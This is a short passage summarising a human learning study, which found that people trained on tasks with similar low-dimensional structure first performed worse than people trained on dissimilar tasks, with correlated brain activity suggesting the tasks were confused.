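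Shared structure can also slow learning. In *The effects of task similarity during representation learning*, Menghi, Johnston and colleagues trained people on tasks whose low-dimensional structures were either similar or different. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the group with similar structures performed worse. Brain activity for the tasks was correlated in that group and anticorrelated in the other, which suggests that similar representations may have made the tasks easier to confuse. Practice reduced the difference, so shared structure may slow learning at first even if it helps later.
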